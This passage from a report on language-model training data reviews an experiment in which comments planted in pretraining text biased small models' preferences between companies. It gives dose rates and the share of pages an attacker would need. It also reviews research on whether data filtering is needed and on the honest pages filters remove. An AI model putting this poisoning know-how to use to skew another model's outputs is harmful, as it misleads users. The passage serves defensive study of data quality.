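| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
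| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction training, the small dose affected larger models more, while the large dose affected all sizes about equally. Instruction training then removed more of the bias from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the large dose's effect, and the largest kept 14%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

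The smaller dose is more realistic. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, which is 5% of a 750-word page. At that length, a dose of 0.001% would require a comment on one in 5,000 documents in the finished corpus, and a dose of 0.1% would require a comment on one in 50.

This experiment comes closer than the others to showing that manipulation can harm a model, because planted text did change the model's preferences. But the researchers put the text directly into the training data of small models, and commercial models are far larger and go through more training afterwards. The study did not involve purchased engagement or show that anyone has influenced a released model this way.

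### The case against filtering

Filtering may eventually become unnecessary. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power, the best filter is no filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of the text kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Common English words | 50.4% |
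| Repetition | 45.3% |
| English language | 28.2% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| *DataComp-LM*'s full set, with its quality classifier | 2.1% |

Researchers trained models of different sizes on filtered and unfiltered versions of a text sample, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner datasets. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample.

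This is partly because filtering leaves little text to train on. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so training a model on 10 billion tokens would mean repeating the same text more than 700 times. The unfiltered sample would need only about 15 repeats and contains more for the model to learn.

The team repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated the trend to a pool of 240 trillion. They estimate that unfiltered text would outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run in the 2025 estimate they cite. They expect filters to remain useful until then.

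Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk text, but it was not designed to mislead. Some of it was made-up words in random order, and the rest was real pages with their words shuffled. Large models coped well with both kinds and even learned from the shuffled pages. This is weak evidence about how models handle a fluent article that recommends a bad blender. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text can do harm, and they expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads that often.

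One paper argues that false text of this kind is rare, based on a check of Common Crawl pages that matched exam questions in four subjects. An AI model judged that at least ten times as many pages supported the correct answer as contradicted it. However, few people pay to spread false answers in subjects such as astronomy, and the check did not cover product rankings or invented news stories, where a planted page may have little competition. The pages also date from before 2023, so they largely predate AI-written content farms and articles aimed at chatbots.

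The team's mathematical explanation has a similar limit. It shows that a large enough model can handle good and bad data separately if their inputs are completely distinct. Random strings look nothing like ordinary writing, but a paid review is meant to look like an honest one, so the explanation doesn't show that a larger model would keep the two apart.

### Honest pages that filters remove

Stricter filters keep out more spam but also remove legitimate pages. Penedo and colleagues found that common blocklists included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites. A single bad host can get a whole platform blocked, including harmless pages such as a hobbyist's bicycle blog. Lists of forbidden words also tend to remove medical and legal pages, because a page about sexual health or a court ruling may need the same words as a pornography site.

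Other rules remove useful text because its formatting is unusual. Some discard mathematics because formulas contain too few letters. RefinedWeb's original limits on line length and character types would have removed books and computer code from *The Pile*, so the team had to change them. C4's punctuation rule would remove the ingredients from many recipes, leaving only the instructions.

RefinedWeb's rule is more likely to discard short pages. If the buttons and counters around a post add up to 12 words, they are 6% of a 200-word answer, and the rule would discard the whole page. The same 12 words are only 0.6% of a 2,000-word advertisement, so the rule would delete just those lines.

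Penedo and colleagues warn that filtering rules written for English can remove too much text in other languages, and they cite evidence that heavy filtering can affect minorities more than others. Yet planted text may be a greater danger in languages with little text online, because an attacker can supply a large share of it with fewer pages.

Deleting all comments before training would stop the attack that HALFLIFE measures, but it would also remove readers' corrections and answers. A corpus builder could instead compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. This would also delay honest comments, but not exclude them permanently.

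A stricter quality classifier can also make models worse at some tasks. When Hugging Face raised the threshold of its educational filter above 3, models improved on questions that test knowledge and reasoning. But they became much worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions and at answering practical questions about physical objects, which a guide to rebuilding a bicycle hub might help with.
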